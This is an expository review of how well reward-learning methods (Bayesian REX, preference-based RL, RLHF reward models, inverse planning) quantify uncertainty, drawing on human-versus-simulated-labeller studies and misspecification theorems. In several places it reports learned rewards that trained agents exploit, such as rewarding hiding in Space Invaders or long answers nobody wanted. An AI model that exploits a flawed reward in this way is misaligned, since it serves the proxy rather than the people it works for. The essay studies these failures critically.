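In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used human play to check a posterior over rewards. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked demonstrations. For each of several Atari games, they took 12 recordings of a partly trained program playing, ranked them by their true scores, and sampled 200,000 reward functions from the posterior. Each sampled function predicts a return for any new recording. They used the average prediction as the estimate and the 5th percentile as a cautious lower bound.

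One of the researchers then played the games well and badly on purpose. These human games were used only to test the reward after it had been learned. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the researcher played one game well, one badly, one while only pretending to play, and one while seeking out enemy fire. The scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0. The average predicted returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, so they ranked the games correctly, as did the lower bounds. The method also ranked four styles of play in a racing game sensibly.

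It did worse on Space Invaders.

| How the researcher played | Game score | Predicted return, whole game | Predicted return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 515 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shot only two columns of aliens | 315 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fired without dodging | 210 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Shot at own shelters | 80 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Hid behind a shelter | 0 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Missed on purpose | 0 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
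| Fled without shooting | 0 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Sought enemy fire | 0 | 0.5 | (game too short) |

Over whole games, the learned reward ranked the player who hid behind a shelter second, although that player scored nothing. It rewarded survival, and the hiding player survived longer than most. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three best games ranked highest, though the second and third were swapped.

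Even a correct ranking would not show that the posterior was calibrated. The predicted returns are on an arbitrary scale, so we can't tell whether 5.8, the lower bound for the good Beam Rider game, was a valid bound for a game that scored 1,092. Ranking by average return also doesn't depend on the width of the posterior. If every sampled prediction moved nine-tenths of the way towards the average for its game, the intervals would be ten times narrower but the ranking would be the same.

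A fairer test could use the posterior probability that one game is better than another, which does not depend on the scale. About 80% of the pairs that the posterior ranks with 80% probability should be in the right order. But the four Beam Rider games make only six pairs, and one person played all four and made them different on purpose.

The lower bound can also fail badly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers tested a program that did nothing. It scored zero but survived for almost 100,000 steps. Its lower bound was 842.5, while the average prediction for a program that scored about 888 was only 55.8. Adding one ranked recording of the idle program corrected the order, but this fix requires someone to notice the problem first.

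### The missing comparison

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that reports coverage, or how often a regret bound holds, for the same method with both simulated and human demonstrators. The searches could have missed a paper published only in a journal. In one of the closest studies, Bajgar and colleagues measured coverage for QVIRL, but only with simulated demonstrators. In another, *CRED*, the reward was known and the participants were human, but they gave comparisons instead of demonstrations, and the outcome was a correlation.

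*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares real and synthetic demonstrators. In a simulated road-intersection task, the human demonstrations earned an average reward of 12.3 and the synthetic ones 13.1. The averages are close, but the mistakes may still differ. The synthetic demonstrators had uniform noise added to their actions, and the paper warns that such data "may never capture the types of mistakes that real users make". The method learns a policy directly, so it has no reward posterior to check.

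*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of methods that learn from preferences, published between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had validated fewer than half of these algorithms with people other than themselves.

Two of the experiments already provide much of what is needed to test calibration. Trinh and colleagues could calculate the true regret of each policy their participants taught and compare it with the robot's final bound. For the tile experiment, Milli and Dragan computed a probability for each of the eight reward functions but reported only how often the most probable one was correct. Grouping those guesses by probability and counting how many in each group were correct would show whether the robot's confidence in the reward was justified.

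## What changes when people give the comparisons?

Comparisons are easier to study than demonstrations in one respect, because a person and a program can judge exactly the same clips. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained the same simulated robot separately on people's answers and on an oracle's. The two versions performed about equally well until the final round of comparisons, after which the one trained on people's answers fell behind. The experiment measured policy performance, not calibration, but it also shows in some detail how people's answers differ from the assumptions built into reward models.

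### The same robot, trained twice

The robot was a two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues held ten rounds of comparisons, one every 20,000 training steps. In each round they chose 200 pairs of clips and had 50 people judge every pair. The participants read a description of the task and could pick either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and trained the reward model on 100 of the labelled pairs. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part and gave an average of 138 answers each.

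The simulated labeller was an oracle, as in most research on learning from comparisons, and answered according to the task's hand-written reward. The table gives the robot's return as a fraction of the return the same learning algorithm achieved when trained directly on that reward.

| Training steps | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
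| First 190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The averages for the early period hide an advantage for people at the very start. In the first round the robot had not yet learned anything about its task, so people and the oracle could label identical pairs. After 20,000 steps of training on those labels alone, people's labels gave the better score in all three tasks: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. (The 1.01 does not mean that the robot could run. The robot it was compared with had barely started to learn either.)

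People's labels did better in that round even though they often differed from the oracle's. The two matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Even for running, the robot trained on people's labels did slightly better than the one trained on the oracle's. Agreement with a simulator is therefore a weak guide to how useful human labels will be.

### Why did people's labels do worse later?

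Metcalf and colleagues conclude that once a robot's behaviour resembles the target, people guide it less well than the oracle does. Confused raters can't be the whole explanation, because people agreed with each other most when their answers seemed to help least. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone gives the same answer, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The majority's match with the oracle fell in the last two rounds for walking, but it rose slightly for standing, where the final gap was by far the largest.

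Another possible explanation is that the robot trained for a further 310,000 steps on a fixed reward function after the last comparisons. That gave it plenty of time to find behaviour that the reward model scored highly but no person had judged. Metcalf and colleagues also suggest that the reward functions learned from people generalised less well to new behaviour close to the target. The late scores reflect all ten rounds in any case, because the two robots behaved differently after the first round and so produced different clips for labelling.

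A good estimate of uncertainty would be most valuable in that final stretch. The reward model was an ensemble, and the researchers used the disagreement between its members as an estimate of uncertainty when choosing which pairs to show. But they did not check whether this disagreement was greater where the learned reward was wrong.

The paper advises other researchers that conclusions from simulated labels will probably carry over to people, except near the end of training. This may be right for policy performance, but the experiment used only one learning algorithm, so it can't show whether a simulator would rank competing algorithms correctly.

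### Ties and majorities

People and the oracle differed most visibly in how often they called ties. In the first round the oracle never did, because two clips almost never earn exactly the same return. People often did, and even when they picked a winner the vote was usually close. Metcalf and colleagues think this is why people's labels worked better early on. When a robot is flailing on the ground in both clips, the oracle still picks a winner, and the reward model learns to tell the clips apart by a trivial difference. From a tie, the model learns that the clips are worth about the same.

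This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because no run used people's labels with the ties removed. The closest test trained the reward model on the 100 pairs that raters agreed on most. Compared with training on 100 random pairs, this gave lower scores for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and a slightly higher score for running (1.08 against 1.01). Training on the 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the lowest score in every task. Discarding the pairs that people disagree about therefore seems to lose useful information, but those pairs are not enough on their own.

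Ties also cause a technical problem for stated confidence. The Bradley-Terry model gives two options a total probability of 1, which leaves nothing for "equal". The usual solution is to count a tie as half a vote for each clip. If p is the probability that the model gives to the first clip, a tie then contributes a factor of

√(p(1 − p))

where the likelihood should be. The factor is largest at p = 1/2, so it pushes the two rewards together as intended. But it isn't the probability of any answer that a person could give under the model. A posterior built from such factors loses the coverage guarantee, even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly whenever they do choose.

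Taking the majority of 50 answers creates a different problem, because it hides how noisy each person's answers are. Suppose each person independently picks the better clip 60% of the time and nobody calls the clips equal. The majority will then pick the better clip about 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference implies a difference in reward more than five times as large as a 60% preference. Rewards inferred from the majority would describe the group, and an analyst who used them to predict one person's choices would be far too confident. The low kappa in the first round suggests that individual answers were this noisy.

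A majority vote also removes only independent mistakes. If most people misread a clip in the same way, 50 votes will confirm the error.

### Whose reward keeps the score?

Metcalf and colleagues scored every robot with the hand-written reward, which was also the source of the oracle's labels. This gave the oracle an advantage, because a robot that did what people wanted would still lose points wherever their wishes differed from that reward. For example, the walking robot trained on people's answers has both feet off the ground in one frame, so strictly speaking it was running. The labels may be at fault, or the participants may have considered running a perfectly good way to move. The researchers would have had to ask people to judge the finished robots to find out.

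*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this possibility. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. Each clip's return under the simulator's reward was shown above it, as a hint for difficult cases. Even so, for one kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues suggest that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to someone watching.

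They don't report how often this happened over all 400 comparisons. The rate matters a good deal, because on a different task, in which a program supplied the labels, raising the share of deliberately reversed labels from 10% to 15% cut the success rate of one version of their method from 98.8% to 46.0%. Displaying the returns probably also increased the volunteers' agreement with the simulator. On the window task, their method learned faster from the volunteers than an established method did, but they did not repeat the task with simulated labels, so the experiment cannot show how much switching to people hurt performance.

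*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that policies trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Eight people rated single clips, instead of comparing two, for the reaching task, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. Each person chose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated rater would not do.

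Differences in the setup may partly explain why this result doesn't match the large late gap for the standing robot. The eight participants rated a fixed set of clips, so they never had to correct a robot that was already nearly right, which is when the walker's human labels fell short. They were also told what to value. For the reaching task, the instructions ranked staying near the target first, reaching it several times second, and reaching it once and leaving last. Such guidance brings people's judgments closer to the simulator's reward. Seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI, so they may have understood the aim better than most people would.

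According to the paper's analysis of noisy ratings, the method still learns the right order of clips as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Random inconsistency therefore does little harm, but the condition would fail if people shared a liking for something the simulator penalises. The small gap could mean that people differed from the simulator mostly at random, or that the instructions had removed the systematic differences.

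*Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compares human and simulated teachers directly. The study had 18 participants and a between-subjects design, with different people in each condition. The researchers looked at which clips each kind of teacher preferred and how the trained agents behaved. The abstract does not include a result on which kind of teacher did better, so the study can't be counted as evidence for either.

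All the studies so far evaluate the learned behaviour, most of them with a reward that the participants may not have shared. A robot's return can fall because people answered carelessly, because they wanted something else, or because the learning method made a wrong assumption about how they answer. Noise is a fair explanation only in the first case. Telling the three causes apart requires participants whose reward the experimenter knows.

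### What do people compare?

Learning methods usually assume that people comparing two clips add up the reward within each and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people judge differently. In one of their examples, two clips show a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward in the second clip, and nothing reduces it in the first, so the first has the higher partial return, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

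Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret. This is the usual idea of regret applied to a few seconds of behaviour: the value that the actions in the clip lose compared with acting optimally from the same starting point. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given state. Both models then apply the Bradley-Terry formula. The score of a clip is its partial return in one model and minus its regret in the other.

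Suppose a crash has a reward of −10, a scrape has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The car heading for the wall starts in a safe state worth 0, earns 0 during the clip and ends in a state worth −10, so its regret is 10. The escaping car starts in a state worth −1, because the best it can do is scrape the wall. It earns −1 and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is 0. The partial-return model predicts that a person will prefer the car heading for the wall 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the escaping car more than 99.99% of the time.

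An observer who assumes partial return will misread her answers. If she prefers the escape in 19 out of 20 such pairs, the observer must conclude that scraping the wall is better than not touching it. With β at 1 and a flat prior, the most likely reward for a scrape is +2.9 (95% credible interval 1.5 to 6.6), while the true value is −1. The observer would still predict her next answer well, giving the escape a probability of 95%.

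Even when people do compare clips by partial return, their answers can also leave the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no answer about equally long clips, but it can change the best behavior in a task that ends at a goal. A robot hurries to the goal if it loses 1 point per step, but avoids it forever if it gains 1 point per step. An exact posterior would include both possibilities unless the prior excluded one, so a regret bound calculated from it would be suitably large. A method that reports a single best reward does not show this uncertainty.

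Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes are not. In their grid tasks, which end when the robot reaches a goal or fails, the partial-return model performed very poorly with both synthetic and human answers until they added a correction.

### Human answers with a known reward

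To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, and assigned them a reward function to judge by. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Every move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and there were coins to pick up and roadblocks to avoid. Participants learned these values from instructions and practice games, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers removed the data of people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

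The researchers gave both models the true reward and measured how well they predicted answers that were not used for fitting. They fitted one scale factor per model, which has the same role as β.

| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model clearly predicted participants' preferences better than the partial-return model, though neither described these people precisely. A more direct check also favored the regret model. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Under the partial-return model, there would be no such tendency.

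Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. The comprehension filter made the test easier for that model by removing the people least likely to recognise optimal behaviour. Excluding anyone who preferred hitting a sheep is reasonable if the aim is to compare two models of attentive people, but a deployed system also has to provide confidence estimates for inattentive people.

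The researchers also inferred a reward from the answers, as if they didn't know the true reward, and then used the true reward to score the best policy for the inferred one. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. This suggests that a wrong model of how people compare clips can do little harm to the final policy when there is plenty of data.

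Knox and colleagues collected some of the pairs of clips only to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the model's policies were worse than acting at random, so the choice of clips mattered at least as much as the number of answers.

The regret model again did better with synthetic answers. The researchers created 100 random versions of the delivery task and let each model learn from answers it had generated itself. The regret model reached near-optimal performance in more of the tasks at every amount of data, with or without noise in the answers. Because each model learned from its own answers, this shows how informative the answers would be if people followed the model exactly, but only the human data can show whether they do.

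The two experiments also bear on the oracle that Metcalf and colleagues used. It ranks clips by partial return, as do the simulated teachers in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. If people consider where a clip leads as well as what happens in it, adding random errors to such an oracle won't make it answer like a person, because the errors would fall on the wrong comparisons.

How people answer may also depend on how the experimenter asks. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design can lead people to judge either the quality of decisions or the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea and proposes interfaces that bring people's answers closer to the model an algorithm assumes, without changing the reward those people have in mind. If such interfaces work, a method could be well calibrated with one interface and poorly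 calibrated with another.

The delivery data would allow at least a rough test of reward calibration, since the true reward is known and Knox and colleagues have published the answers. They inferred a single best reward, so there are no intervals to check yet. All 50 people were assigned the same reward, which would limit the test because even an exact method can have coverage far from 95% at one particular reward. Intervals that missed most of the dollar values by a wide margin would still be informative.

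### Calibration against labels

Reward models for language models learn from far more comparisons. The training sets in *RewardUQ* range from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs of answers, and the paper does measure calibration. It tests a dropout method, a Bayesian version of a model's final layer, and two kinds of ensemble. Each method gives every answer a score and an uncertainty, which together define a range. To get an upper limit on the probability that answer A beats answer B, the method combines the top of A's range with the bottom of B's.

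*RewardUQ* reports a low expected calibration error. It also reports an error for the limits, which measures how far the observed frequency in each bin exceeds the average upper limit there. This error was below 0.01 for the two models whose results the paper plots in detail, and typically below 0.04 across all models. The main exception was one ensemble, whose limits became much worse with the largest language model. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%.

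The low error for the limits is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only limits that are too tight. A method that gave an upper limit of 100% for every pair would have no error. The researchers also chose the width of the ranges, using two standard deviations on either side of the score for two of the methods and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian one. *RewardUQ* doesn't attach a probability such as 95% to any of these ranges, so their coverage can't be checked against a stated level. The researchers kept only settings with low calibration errors on a validation set, although they took the final measurements on different data.

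It is also doubtful whether these results reflect human judgments. The main training set, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback, according to the title of the paper that introduced it. *RewardUQ* does not say who chose the preferred answers in its test set, RewardBench, or in its two other training sets. Its figures therefore show that a reward model can predict a set of labels with reasonable calibration, but they are not evidence about human raters. Gleave and Irving's comparisons of summaries are better evidence about human raters because people provided the labels.

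Even with human labels, the result would show only predictive calibration. A label records which answer someone chose, not how much they valued either one. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, regardless of their content. A reward model that gives the longer answer an extra 1.39 points will predict that choice with 80% probability every time and have zero calibration error. The rater may value length, or she may use it as a quick sign of thoroughness because she has no time to read both answers. The labels are the same in both cases, but in the second, a language model trained on this reward will write long answers that she doesn't want.

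Pooling many people's answers can also hide real disagreement. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that all the labels come from a single fixed reward function and that any disagreement is noise. If half of 1,000 raters strongly prefer a brief answer and the other half strongly prefer a detailed one, the model will correctly predict an even split. With a flat prior, its 95% credible interval for the difference in reward will run from about −0.12 to 0.12. This is a high-confidence estimate that the two answers are worth nearly the same, even though every rater strongly prefers one of them.

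## How does a systematic bias make a reward posterior confident and wrong?

A systematic bias pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out over many choices as random mistakes do. An observer who treats the bias as random error therefore grows more and more certain of a wrong reward. This can happen quickly, as in the two-prize case.

### A prize at half its worth

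Suppose a distant prize is worth 2 to a person, a nearby one is worth 1, and her β is 2. A Boltzmann-rational chooser would take the distant prize 88% of the time. But this person is impatient, and when she chooses, she counts anything she has to wait for at half its worth. The two prizes then seem equally good to her, so she takes each half the time.

An observer who knows her β but not her impatience can explain an even split only with θ = 1. Each choice adds β²p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate (one over its variance), where p is the probability of taking the distant prize. For her, this is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so after n choices the posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The table compares typical 95% intervals for her and for an unbiased simulated chooser with the same θ and β.

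| Choices | Impatient person | Unbiased simulated chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

After three choices, her interval is wide enough to contain the true value, 2. After 20 choices, it contains 2 only if she takes the distant prize at least 15 times, which has about a 2% chance of happening. After 100 choices, the true value is ten standard deviations from the estimate.

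Her intervals are also narrower than the unbiased chooser's, because under the Boltzmann model an even split of choices gives a more precise estimate of θ than choices that nearly all go the same way. The observer is therefore more confident about the biased chooser, whose reward he gets wrong, than about the unbiased one.

No test of predictive calibration would reveal the problem, because the observer expects an even split and sees one. But a regret bound would fail. If a machine always fetches her the nearby prize, the 95% bound on regret after 100 choices is about 0.16 per trip, while the true regret is 1.

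Assuming that the chooser is less reliable would only delay the error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. With β = 0.2, the observer's interval after 100 choices would run from about −1 to 3, which contains 2. After 10,000 choices, it would again run from 0.8 to 1.2, which excludes 2.

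These figures assume that the distant prize really is worth 2 to her. If she prefers to have things soon, and would stand by that preference on reflection, then θ = 1 is correct and there is no bias. Her choices are the same either way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from one data set just by preferring simple explanations.

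### The closest wrong reward

The same thing happens with other models and other biases. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a model's predictions fit what a person does:

D(θ) = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a | θ)).

Here q(a) is how often the person takes action a, and p(a | θ) is how often the model expects her to take it if her reward is θ. The divergence is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise. After n choices, the data favour a reward θ₁ over another reward θ₂ by a factor of about

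exp(n × (D(θ₂) − D(θ₁))).

The posterior therefore concentrates on the reward with the smallest divergence, whether or not that is the true one. For the impatient person, the divergence D is 0 at θ = 1 and 0.43 at θ = 2, so after twenty evenly split choices the odds are about 5,900 to 1 in favour of the wrong value, θ = 1.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved this for a broad class of models. Under fairly mild conditions, even if the model is wrong, the posterior shrinks towards the closest value and comes to resemble a normal distribution whose standard deviation falls as 1/√n.

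They also showed that a credible interval can have the wrong width, even as an interval for the closest value. In their example, the model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is much smaller than 1, the interval almost always contains the mean.

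Statisticians can correct the posterior's width by using the observed spread of the data instead of the assumed one, but this does not move its centre. For the impatient person, the correction would change nothing, because θ = 1 reproduces her choice frequencies exactly and her choices are independent, so the assumed spread is already correct. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set well calibrated if it contains the closest value at the stated rate. By that definition, the observer's intervals around 1 are well calibrated in large samples, but they are useless as statements about her true reward. A paper can therefore report calibration in this sense without showing reward calibration.

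### When the observer knows the bias

Impatience does less damage if the observer allows for it. Evans and colleagues modelled people who multiply a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), so with k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half. Their method infers k together with the person's preferences. In one example, a hypothetical diner walks through a small town three times, eating at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, because temptation at close range could explain the donut shop visits. A model without this kind of impatience inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The example has no true preference to check against, but 0.59 is suitably modest for three choices that either preference could explain.

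In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such knowledge helps. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the standard planning equation at a time. Some were short-sighted, for example, while others overestimated their control over chance or expected good luck. In 20 random environments with ten states each, the observer computed an exact posterior over 64 possible rewards from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

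The researchers scored each posterior by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward. Lower scores are better. An observer who learned nothing and gave every reward a probability of 1/64 would score 4.16.

When the observer knew the exact kind and degree of irrationality, seven of the eight kinds, most of all optimism, could make inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses, modelled on prospect theory. Each of the seven helped at some strengths and with enough data, but many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference less accurate.

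Irrational behaviour can help an observer infer a person's reward, because a perfectly rational person often does the same thing whatever her reward is, like the oracle that takes the distant prize every time. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, but those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With four possible rewards, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 25%, no better than guessing, for those who planned seven.

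These gains disappeared when the observer's model did not account for the irrationality. Chan and colleagues gave the observer the standard Boltzmann model with β = 10, and the log loss rose so much that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior could be better. The loss from using the wrong model was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

This result is direct evidence about reward calibration, though Chan and colleagues report no coverage figures. If a posterior's probabilities are correct, its average log loss cannot be worse than the prior's, because the data can only add information. A posterior that does worse than a flat prior must therefore be overconfident on average. This happens in one of their gridworlds, where a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann observer infers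 that the farther reward can't be much larger.

Limited attention can mislead an observer in a similar way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driving task in which a driver who overlooks ice may slide into a parked car. An observer who assumes she saw the ice will tend to conclude that she doesn't much mind hitting the car. Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer such blind spots from 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. They could estimate a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than the more dangerous tendency to overlook parked cars.

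A rough model of the bias may be enough to avoid the worst errors. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. They also simulated two kinds of short-sighted people, those who ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps and those who discount the future too steeply. An observer who mistook one kind for the other still did significantly better than the Boltzmann observer. But a better log loss doesn't guarantee correct coverage, and all of these people were simulated, partly because an experimenter can't choose which irrationalities a real person has.

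### How wrong can the estimate be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct reward. They proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one, both about the single reward that makes the data most likely, not about a posterior. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

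The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions. For any model and any data set, one can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this person is most inclined to take, so the error does not come from happening to see unusual actions.

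The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except for an extra liking for tiny ranges of actions around those the observer saw. In the simplest example, she picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if her reward parameter is near 1, and low numbers earn more if it is near 0. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers a parameter near 1, but her parameter is actually near 0 and she greatly overvalues numbers very close to 1.

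Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. Their theorem also has limited bearing on coverage, which is an average over many data sets. This person differs so little from the model that she rarely picks from those tiny ranges, so most of her data sets would look just like those from someone who fits the model.

The encouraging theorem requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward parameter varies, the log-probability of any given action must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error then obeys

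E[squared error] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound is linear in the squared error, so the error itself can grow as the square root of the divergence. To halve the guaranteed error, a researcher must cut the divergence to a quarter.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that one reward fits the data best, but several often fit equally well.

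For short-sighted people, they showed that the divergence is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the discount factors that the observer assumes and the person uses. The limit shrinks to zero as the factors converge, but it is extremely loose. With five actions, rewards up to 4, and factors of 0.98 and 0.9, it is 1,600. The divergence for the impatient person was only 0.43, and that was enough to halve the estimate of θ.

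Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, mainly because they allow any reward function at all. They proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor γ can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The proof uses rewards that include an extra term,

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

which acts like a payment for entering a state and a matching charge for leaving it. If the person's discount factor is also γ, the payments and charges cancel and her behaviour does not change. If her factor differs slightly, a remainder is left over. Since the payments can be as large as one likes, the remainder can swamp everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might prevent this, as long as the true reward is still among them. A reward with one unknown number, as in the two-prize case, leaves no room for such payments.

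They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two rewards can be very close numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders. In the two-prize case, suppose the distant prize is worth 1.05 and the person discounts it by 10%. The observer infers a value of 0.945 and picks the wrong prize, although the estimate is only about 0.1 too low.

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong β alone does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies, as long as the observer knows the person's exact action probabilities. It can still make the posterior's intervals unreliable, as it did for the analyst who assumed β = 5 for a person whose β was 1.

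### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues first tested their encouraging result on simulated people. In three gridworlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal from the actions of a person who either discounted future rewards too steeply or underestimated the 30% chance of slipping off course. Small departures from the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

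For the human test, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one program to imitate all of them. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. An observer who assumed near-optimal play would tend to misplace the pad. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models of the player, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program. As the imitation program's share rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell. In a second version, they kept the observer's model near-optimal and varied the player instead, with a similar result.

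This result is encouraging about the size of the error, and it involves a bias that nobody designed. But the demonstrator in the test was the imitation program, not a person. Pooling ten players averages out the differences between them, and a program that looks only at the current state can't reproduce a player's habits. In the first version, the most accurate model was the demonstrator itself, so the reward error was bound to be small at that end of the scale, but no real observer has access to such a model.

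The method returned only a best estimate, so the experiment did not test calibration, but the setup suggests a posterior would have been extremely confident. Each data set contained 10,000 observations, and the observer chose among 32 possible positions for the pad. If a wrong position fitted the actions better than the true one by an average log-likelihood of 0.001 per action, the odds in its favour would be 22,000 to 1. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

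### Small errors and narrow intervals

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the view that small model errors do limited harm. It considers people whose behaviour matches a reward close to their true one, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the task. A machine that learns from such a person and then acts in a new environment does about as well as the person would, apart from the usual error from limited data. However, the machine's stated confidence can still be wrong even when it performs well.

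Suppose a milder version of the impatient person discounts the distant prize by only 10%. She then picks it 83% of the time instead of 88%, a divergence of only 0.01. With plenty of data, the observer's estimate of θ settles at 1.8 instead of 2. The observer will still correctly fetch the distant prize, with no regret. The table shows how often the 95% interval contains 2, with a prior that gives equal weight to every value from −2 to 4.

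| Choices | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

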